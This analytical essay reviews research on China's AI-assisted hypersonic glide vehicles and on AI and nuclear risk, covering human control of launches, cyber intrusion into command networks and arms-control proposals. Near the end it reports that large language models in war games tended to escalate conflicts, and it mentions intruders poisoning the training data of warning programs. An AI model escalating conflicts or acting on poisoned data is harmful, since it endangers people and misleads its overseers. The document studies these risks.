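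James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment who chaired Saalman's 2013 talk, is concerned about the targets as well as the weapons. In his 2013 book *Silver Bullet?*, as Saalman summarises it, he argues that a conventional strike on a command centre that also serves nuclear forces could provoke a nuclear response. Saalman applies this to China, where sharing command centres may deter an attack in peacetime but could turn a conventional war nuclear if one came anyway. She also worries that officers used to thinking of gliders as usable weapons might think of nuclear-armed ones the same way, though she cites no Chinese text that proposes this.

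In the 2017 paper, Saalman also found the term "rapid response" in about a quarter of her texts, mostly alongside near space, space-based weapons and prompt strike. Zhao Tong had suggested that the term might refer to launch on warning, but Saalman concluded that it could just as easily refer to weapons such as gliders.

### What a neural network adds to flight control

A flight controller compares a vehicle's actual motion with its intended motion and adjusts the controls to reduce the difference. It works best with equations that predict how the vehicle will respond. Those equations are incomplete for a hypersonic vehicle, because the conditions around it change quickly and engineers know some of the forces only roughly.

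Cruise control in a car can illustrate the solution. The program has equations for the car's normal resistance, but they leave out the roof box that the owner has just fitted. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numerical weights that learns to approximate a relationship from data or from its own errors. Here it estimates the missing force, and the controller adds up three terms:

*engine force = known resistance + network's estimate + correction for the current speed error*

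If the driver selects 100 km/h, the known equations give a force of 400 newtons, and the roof box adds another 100. The network's estimate of this extra force starts at zero, so the car runs slightly slow. While it does, the program keeps raising the weights that matter at that speed, and the estimate climbs towards 100 newtons. Once it gets there, the speed error disappears, and the next time the car reaches 100 km/h the right force is available immediately.

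Several of the Chinese papers use a *radial basis function* network, in which each unit responds mainly to conditions near its own centre. In the car, one unit might cover speeds around 60 km/h and another those around 100 km/h, so what the program learns at 100 barely changes its estimate at 60. Dai, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Adaptive Sliding Mode Control of Hypersonic Vehicle*, use such a network to estimate the unknown part of a vehicle's equations and update its weights in real time. They report that in simulation this gave better tracking than traditional methods.

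Such a network helps a vehicle hold a course. It does not choose the target, and it is no more suited to a nuclear warhead than to a conventional one. The general idea dates back to at least 1991, when an American article cited by Saalman called neural networks in weapons "high risk–high payoff".

### From countermeasures to offence?

Saalman reviewed this research in a December 2018 paper, *China’s Integration of Neural Networks into Hypersonic Glide Vehicles*, and again in chapter 4 of the SIPRI volume. Both rest on her review of more than 300 Chinese articles and share much of their wording, so the chapter does not independently confirm the paper.

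Her most secure finding is that Chinese institutes were doing a great deal of original work. Researchers from the Rocket Force, civilian universities and state companies often wrote papers together and increasingly built on one another's results instead of foreign ones. A decade earlier, she writes, Chinese engineers mostly looked for countermeasures to other countries' gliders, but now they were designing their own, and only one study in the survey explicitly focused on interception. She infers from the content of the papers that China was moving towards a more offensive posture, whatever its official doctrine, that its gliders would not remain regional weapons, and that they had "a strong potential" to carry nuclear warheads.

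#### Range

Saalman bases the point about range partly on the articles' vocabulary. More than a third of them concerned "near-space" vehicles, and some discussed "global approximation" (全局逼近).

Near space is the band of altitude above airliners and below satellites, usually taken as about 20 to 100 kilometres. The chapter describes gliders as starting their glide there. Short-range and intercontinental gliders are therefore both near-space vehicles, so the count does not indicate range.

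"Global approximation" has even less to do with geography. In work on neural networks, approximation means matching an unknown mathematical function, and "global" normally means doing so over the whole range of inputs rather than just near one point. In the car example, that would mean estimating the missing force well at every speed. Dai and colleagues use the same Chinese verb, 逼近, for approximating the unknown function in their vehicle's equations. The source Saalman cites for the phrase is a review of adaptive control, where one would expect the mathematical meaning, and she writes of global approximation "for non-linear hypersonic vehicle systems". Yet she uses the phrase to argue that Chinese gliders should not be thought of as short- or intermediate-range weapons, a claim it cannot support.

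Saalman was still right about range. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military, cited in Osborn's *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles* (2026), lists a range of up to 2,000 kilometres for the DF-17 glider system and up to 8,000 for the newer DF-27. Her earlier work gave better grounds for expecting this, since nearly half the studies she reviewed in 2014 dealt with long-range systems.

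#### The missing interception papers

Before a defender can intercept a glider, it has to track the glider and predict where it will go. Chinese researchers were publishing on both problems throughout the years in question:

- Wang, Li and colleagues (2014), in *A tracking model for near space hypersonic slippage leap maneuvering target*, worked at a naval aviation university and a PLA unit.
- Guo, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking Algorithms for Near Space Hypersonic Target*, reviewed tracking methods and stressed their value for air and aerospace defence.
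- Zhai, Lei and colleagues (2016), in *Trajectory prediction of hypersonic vehicle based on adaptive IMM*, came from an air force school of air and missile defence.
- Li and Xiong (2018), in *Adaptive tracking model for near space hypersonic jumping gliding target*, came from the Air Force Early Warning Academy.

Three of these four titles use the word "target" for the glider, as a defender would, rather than "vehicle", so a search for papers on hypersonic vehicles could easily miss them. Saalman does not give her search terms.

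Her own 2018 bibliography includes some of this work, with at least three titles about tracking gliders or predicting their paths. She mentions one of these papers, which uses the "Singer model", in a discussion of flight control, although that model is a standard way for a tracker to describe a manoeuvring target. Another is by Xiong and a colleague at the same Early Warning Academy, whose name she translates as the "Air Force Prediction Institute".

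Her count may still be accurate, because a paper on tracking does not explicitly focus on interception, but it is a poor measure of how much effort China puts into defence. More recent work also addresses defence. Sun, Yang and Ma (2023), in *Trajectory prediction in pipeline form for intercepting hypersonic gliding vehicles*, use a neural network to predict a glider's path so that a defender can intercept it. Liang, Gao and Jing, in *Trajectory prediction algorithm based on maneuver analysis for hypersonic glide vehicles*, justify similar research by citing growing defence demands. Both teams are at the Harbin Institute of Technology, which Saalman lists among the main centres of Chinese glider research.

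The change over time is also hard to judge, because Saalman assembled her samples differently. The 2014 sample included every article she had found on prompt global strike, and articles about an American weapon will tend to discuss how to counter it. The 2018 sample centres on hypersonic vehicles and neural networks, where most authors are working on how to make a vehicle fly, so part of the shift could come from the choice of papers. China's flight tests are firmer evidence that it was serious about building gliders, and Saalman counted seven in two years in her 2017 paper.

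#### Posture and payload

Building more gliders does not show that China's posture has become offensive. A country that intends only to retaliate still needs missiles that can reach their targets, and will look for new ways through its opponent's defences as they improve. Saalman herself wrote in 2014 that the WU-14 might strengthen stability by protecting China's deterrent. Showing a change of posture would require evidence about when China plans to fire, for example from exercises or orders, and papers on flight control contain no such evidence.

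The argument for a nuclear role has a similar gap. Saalman reasons that a weapon designed to defeat US missile defences is likely to be nuclear. That would follow if those defences protected American cities, but the United States also defends its bases and ships in Asia, and China would want to get past those defences with conventional missiles too. The 2018 Chinese article she quotes on the purpose of such vehicles gives "aircraft carrier battle groups and strategic command centres" as examples of the defended targets. A Chinese military expert quoted in the Pentagon's 2024 report said the DF-17's main purpose was to strike foreign bases and fleets in the Western Pacific.

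Saalman also cites PLA generals and admirals who stressed the nuclear possibility to her. This evidence is more direct than anything in the journals, though she does not quote them. Her reasoning is stronger for a longer-range glider such as the DF-27, because a weapon that can threaten the American homeland would face the homeland's defences.

### Avoiding interceptors

The networks described so far keep a vehicle on course, but Chinese researchers have also studied whether a program could decide when to deviate from it. In August 2026 the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, published Kris Osborn's paper on this work. Osborn focuses on a 2022 article in which researchers at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics propose using deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, to help a glider evade interceptors. Osborn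 writes that engineers currently program most of a glider's manoeuvres before launch.

Osborn finds little evidence that the PLA has adopted the idea. The main evidence is a September 2025 article in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which credits the DF-17 with "stronger defense penetrating capability". Osborn suggests that this could refer to AI-enabled guidance, but warns that the newspaper may exaggerate. The quoted passage does not mention AI, and any glider that is hard to intercept would fit the description.

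Neural networks can fail in situations unlike those they were trained on, and Osborn thinks the Nanjing authors may have been too optimistic about reliability. It is also unclear whether they considered the defences the United States is actually developing, which include satellites to track a glider continuously and an interceptor to hit it during its glide. Osborn expects the interceptor perhaps as early as 2029, and notes that its designers could also use neural networks, to adjust when a glider changes course or to feed it misleading signals.

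Saalman is less cautious in the summary of her February 2026 survey. Under the heading of AI in nuclear and nuclear-related systems, she writes that China "has integrated" precision guidance and manoeuvrability in its gliders and in the DF-26 missile. In the introduction, she refers only to systems that "are thought to incorporate AI". This wording fits the public evidence better. Six months later, Osborn still considered it unclear whether any Chinese glider could use AI to avoid an interceptor.

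## Human control, cyber risk and confidence-building

SIPRI's project on AI and nuclear risk ended in June 2020 with *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), a report on eight of the nuclear-armed states. The researchers expected these states to adopt machine learning slowly, with effects that would vary by region. Machine learning could destabilise an unequal relationship by adding to the stronger side's advantage, or stabilise one in which the two sides were already roughly matched. A state's investment in AI could also do harm just by frightening its rivals, even before it produced any weapons.

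The authors warned above all against haste. They knew of no reliable way to test whether a machine-learning system was safe, and they advised states to keep such systems out of nuclear command and control until someone found a reliable test. They feared that some governments would lower their standards to stay ahead of competitors.

Their recommendations start with agreeing on a vocabulary and a realistic picture of the danger. Governments could then publish more about their military AI policies, work together on safety problems and finally negotiate limits. The most specific limits concern early warning. Different types of sensor should feed recognition programs trained on different data, trained people should check the results, and the people who run the warning system should not also authorise a launch.

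### Enabler or trigger?

In *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, SIPRI's press release for the report, Saalman called AI technologies "enablers" and thought they were unlikely to be "the trigger for nuclear weapon use". She wanted analysts to pay attention to regional trends, political tension and misread signals as well as AI.

Some recent incidents support her. In December 2016 China seized an American underwater drone and returned it about a week later, without much damage to relations. Seizing a submarine with a crew would almost certainly have done serious damage.

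A workshop participant described a case in which a non-nuclear American ally loses control of an underwater surveillance vehicle and tells nobody. Russian sensors near the naval base at Murmansk detect the unidentified vehicle, and Russia puts naval and air forces on high alert. The United States sees this and does the same. This case is harder to classify because the machine's failure starts the sequence and political tension makes it dangerous.

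Boulanin and colleagues put the claim more carefully than Saalman did in the press release. They find it hard to imagine AI *alone* as the determining trigger. That is easy to accept, since hardly anything would cause a nuclear war alone, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. The claim still helps in choosing remedies. For example, a phone call from the ally could have stopped the Murmansk sequence even if no engineer had improved the vehicle.

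### What inspectors could check

Nishida Michiru, a disarmament official in Japan's foreign ministry, explains in the 2019 volume why AI is hard to bring under arms control. The parties to a treaty must be able to distinguish the controlled object from other things and verify each other's compliance. Control is also easier if the object has few other uses. Missiles and their launchers met these conditions fairly well, which is why the superpowers limited them long before they agreed on procedures for inspecting warheads. Machine learning, by contrast, has many civilian uses and spreads quickly. A weapon's owner could also change its software soon after an inspection without the inspector knowing.

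Nishida therefore puts more hope in rules about behaviour. States could agree not to deploy autonomous weapons within a certain distance of each other's mobile missile launchers, an idea he takes from the RAND researchers Geist and Lohn. They could also exchange regular visits, which would not need to prove compliance to build confidence over time. He is less sure about hotlines, because autonomous weapons might leave leaders no time to talk.

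He would encourage the use of AI in early warning because better detection could prevent a mistaken launch. But early warning is one of the areas where Boulanin and colleagues most fear premature adoption. The two positions are compatible only if someone first works out how to test the software.

In her closing chapter, Saalman cites the view of Nishida and Vadim Kozyulin that the world had a brief opportunity for arms control while machine learning was still immature. Others at the workshops objected that nobody could define what to control and that old disputes already hindered the existing forums. US experts added that earlier treaties had limited development and testing, but they thought such limits were no longer feasible because states were acquiring AI so fast.

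Technology experts at the Beijing workshop preferred to build limits into the systems themselves, so that no part could exceed its own level of authority. For instance, a warning program might be able to alert an officer but have no connection through which to send a launch order. This would be a useful safeguard for the country that adopted it, but a rival would still have to trust that it was in place.

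### An intruder in the command network

Spying on a nuclear command network requires much the same access as sabotaging it. If Chinese technicians found American code in a network that carries launch orders, they might be able to work out what it had copied, but not what the Americans planned to do with it later. Blinding an enemy's sensors and cutting its communications would be sensible first moves in a disarming strike, so in a crisis the technicians' superiors would have reason to fear that the code was preparation for one. They might send missile launchers out of their garrisons. American satellites would detect the movement, and officials in Washington, who knew that they had only been spying, might conclude that China was preparing to attack.

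*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), which Saalman co-wrote, cites a dialogue in which Chinese and American experts identified this kind of espionage as a risk to stability. The experts also worried about attacks on systems with both civilian and military uses, where the attacker may not intend any nuclear effect, and about third parties who might break in to provoke a war.

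AI could make such operations more powerful. Liu Yangyue fears that intruders could poison the training data of cyber defences. If they did the same to a warning program, its operators might be unable to explain its wrong answers. Even an intruder who changes nothing can do damage, because operators who discover the breach may stop trusting a program that still works.

Some nuclear doctrines already allow for escalation from a non-nuclear attack. In 2018 the United States said that it would consider a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", which Su and colleagues take to include cyberattacks. In practice, states have been more restrained. Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radars, warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Russia was already at war and knew who had attacked it,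 whereas a government that finds hidden code in its command network may not know who put it there or why.

Saalman also co-wrote a 2023 SIPRI paper mapping cyber-related incidents involving missiles and satellites, and a 2024 SIPRI report on cyber risk reduction in China, Russia, the United States and the European Union. Su and colleagues suggest cyber risk management as a model for AI safety standards covering the whole life of a nuclear weapon.

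### Who decides on a launch?

Governments broadly agree that people should stay in charge of nuclear weapons, but they use different terms for it. *Human control* is the general principle that people, not machines, decide whether to use a weapon. With a human *in the loop*, a machine cannot act until a person approves, whereas with a human *on the loop*, it acts unless a person stops it.

The US Defense Department prefers the term *human judgement* for conventional weapons. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped draft it, argues that talk of a human in the loop wrongly implies that someone supervises a weapon all the way to impact. The United States does use that phrase, and "human control", for nuclear weapons. Saalman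 points out that two standards are awkward for dual-capable systems, which can carry either kind of warhead.

Suppose a program reports incoming missiles, and a leader with a few minutes to decide approves a launch because of that report. Because the launch required the leader's approval, a human was in the loop, and the launch satisfies a simple promise of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

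The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review sets a higher standard by committing the United States to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. Giving the president a warning that nobody had checked would arguably break that commitment. Whether the leader exercised human judgement depends on what other evidence was available and whether there was time to consider it. The word "appropriate" does not specify how much judgement is enough.

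A 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons, as summarised by Su and colleagues, lists more concrete requirements. People should have enough information about the system and the situation, and be able to interrupt or deactivate the weapon. The imagined launch fails the first requirement if the program cannot show why it raised the alarm. It fails the second because nobody can recall a ballistic missile. States drew up these requirements with non-nuclear weapons in mind, but they show that the leader's approval does little to guarantee human control.

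Better warning software could lead officers to believe more false alarms, because they may trust it more. In an example with invented numbers, an old system produces ten false alarms in a decade, and wary officers believe one in 100 of them, for an expected 0.1 believed false alarms (10 × 0.01). A new system produces only one false alarm in a decade, but officers have come to trust it and have a one-in-five chance of believing that alarm, so the expected number doubles to 0.2 (1 × 0.2). The new system is safer only if officers would believe fewer than one in ten of its false alarms.

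A Russian expert at one of the SIPRI workshops thought this kind of accident unlikely, saying that false warnings happen "all the time" and that states with weapons on alert have learned to check them against other systems before acting. Others replied that an insecure state might lack the money or the will to do the same, and usually gave North Korea as the example.

Other experts doubt that a promise of human control achieves much. The researchers Saltini and Pan, whom Su and colleagues quote, call such commitments "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and a governance framework. Officials from some non-nuclear states object to the principle because it might seem to legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons. Partly for this reason, the United States omitted a sentence on nuclear weapons from the updated version of its 2023 political declaration on military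 AI.

Another gap is that a leader who is kept in the loop could still follow AI advice to escalate. In several studies and war games, large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have tended to escalate conflicts. Saalman reports one proposed explanation, that their training texts contain more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down.

### Proposals from 2025

Su and colleagues try to get beyond the general principle. Among their proposals are:

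- a United Nations study that would ask states which AI risks to nuclear stability they consider most urgent
- an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems
- a shutdown mechanism for AI in nuclear systems, modelled on a commitment that technology companies made in Seoul in 2024
- rules for encounters between AI-enabled forces, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea
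- hotlines for incidents involving AI, which could be particularly useful to India and Pakistan
- national declarations on AI in nuclear forces, perhaps with the endorsement of the UN Security Council

The authors believe that nobody yet operates such a weapon, so a ban on it alone would not require states to give up existing weapons. But they add that the ban might have to cover all dual-capable platforms, because states could otherwise evade it by calling a system conventional. Negotiators would then have to define autonomy for a large class of existing weapons. Many guided missiles already steer themselves to the target without supervision, so a broad definition would prohibit weapons that states have relied on for decades, while a narrow one would prohibit very little. Under either definition, the problem Nishida raises about replaceable software would remain.

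An enemy who learned how to trigger the shutdown mechanism could disable part of a country's deterrent, so a government that already worries about its second-strike capability would probably refuse to install one, or at least refuse to describe it to anyone.

Rules for encounters at sea seem the most practical of these ideas, because each navy can see whether the other side's vehicles keep their distance, whatever software they run. Such rules could build on the voluntary code for unplanned naval encounters adopted in 2014, which China, France, Russia and the United States have already joined. A hotline would suit the same kind of incident. It may be too slow when missiles are in the air, as Nishida suspects, but it would have been quick enough for the lost vehicle near Murmansk.

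### The Biden–Xi statement and China's wording

The American and Chinese governments held their first official meeting on AI in May 2024. It produced no joint statement, reportedly in part because the United States wanted to discuss responsible competition while China wanted relief from limits on technology transfers. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

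A year later, China's white paper on arms control called for human control over all "relevant weapon systems" and did not single out nuclear ones. Saalman sees this as a sign of continuing ambiguity. China had used the same phrase at the United Nations in 2021, so its officials may have returned to familiar language. The literal wording could cover nuclear weapons and many other systems, but China can decide which ones are relevant. The white paper is therefore weak evidence that Beijing has abandoned the 2024 commitment, and it does not clarify what that commitment requires.

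American policy was also unsettled when Saalman published her survey in February 2026. The Trump administration had not issued a nuclear posture review in 2025, but it had not explicitly withdrawn the 2022 wording. The head of US Strategic Command had repeated that wording to the Senate in March 2025.

### Comparing functions

In her survey of China, India and the United States, Saalman finds that the United States publishes by far the most about AI and nuclear weapons, with China a distant second, while Indian officials largely avoid the subject. China and India have not joined the declarations from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, although more than 60 countries endorsed the 2024 text.

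With official policy so uneven, she turns to technical journals, news reports and industry publications, and sorts what she finds by the job that AI does. Her examples include the following:

| Function | China | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing images | Taijing-4 03 radar satellite, believed to carry AI processors | Rafale fighter with an AI accelerator for aerial images | B-52 bombers, with plans for AI-driven sensor pods |
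| Flying uncrewed aircraft | GJ-11 combat drone, which AI could help to operate | Ghatak combat drone, in development | Valkyrie combat drone, which AI programs have flown |
| Research, production and upkeep | Materials and simulation research at a nuclear weapons institute | Missile production at a defence laboratory | Modelling to maintain the nuclear stockpile |

Saalman argues that such comparisons are a better basis for talks than doctrine, because the public information is more evenly spread among the three countries. Discussions of doctrine may also get held up over the meaning of "control", while comparing image analysis raises questions that delegates could answer, such as whether an analyst looks at the picture before a commander acts on it.

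Some of the survey's evidence is shaky. The summary presents AI in China's H-6N and H-20 bombers as fact, as it does with gliders, but in the main text Saalman writes only that the bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion". She dates reports about two Chinese satellites to May 2022 and May 2024 but cites an April 2022 *Asia Times* article for both, so either the dates or the citation must be wrong. She also describes the F-22 fighter as technically nuclear-capable, although the US Air Force gives it no nuclear role. Manufacturers and the trade press have reason to advertise AI, and outsiders often cannot tell whether "AI-enabled" refers to a neural network or ordinary software.

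Even an accurate list of where a program is used would not show who checks its output. That person's role depends on procedures, and discussing procedures brings the talks back to doctrine. Comparing functions is therefore a good way to choose questions, but officials still have to answer them.

Governments may decline to discuss the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, as Indian officials did when Saalman interviewed them in 2018. Unofficial experts can speak more freely in a track-two dialogue, where they can discuss a published report without confirming a secret. Boulanin and colleagues recommend starting with such meetings, then having officials join the experts, and leaving negotiation to governments.

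Saalman's best-documented role in this kind of dialogue is her work on the 2018 Beijing workshop. She also belongs to the Committee on International Security and Arms Control, a body of the US National Academies that holds unofficial talks with foreign experts, but her membership does not show which talks she has joined. The influence of such meetings on governments is difficult to trace. Saalman herself attributes the Biden–Xi statement to the official talks of May 2024.
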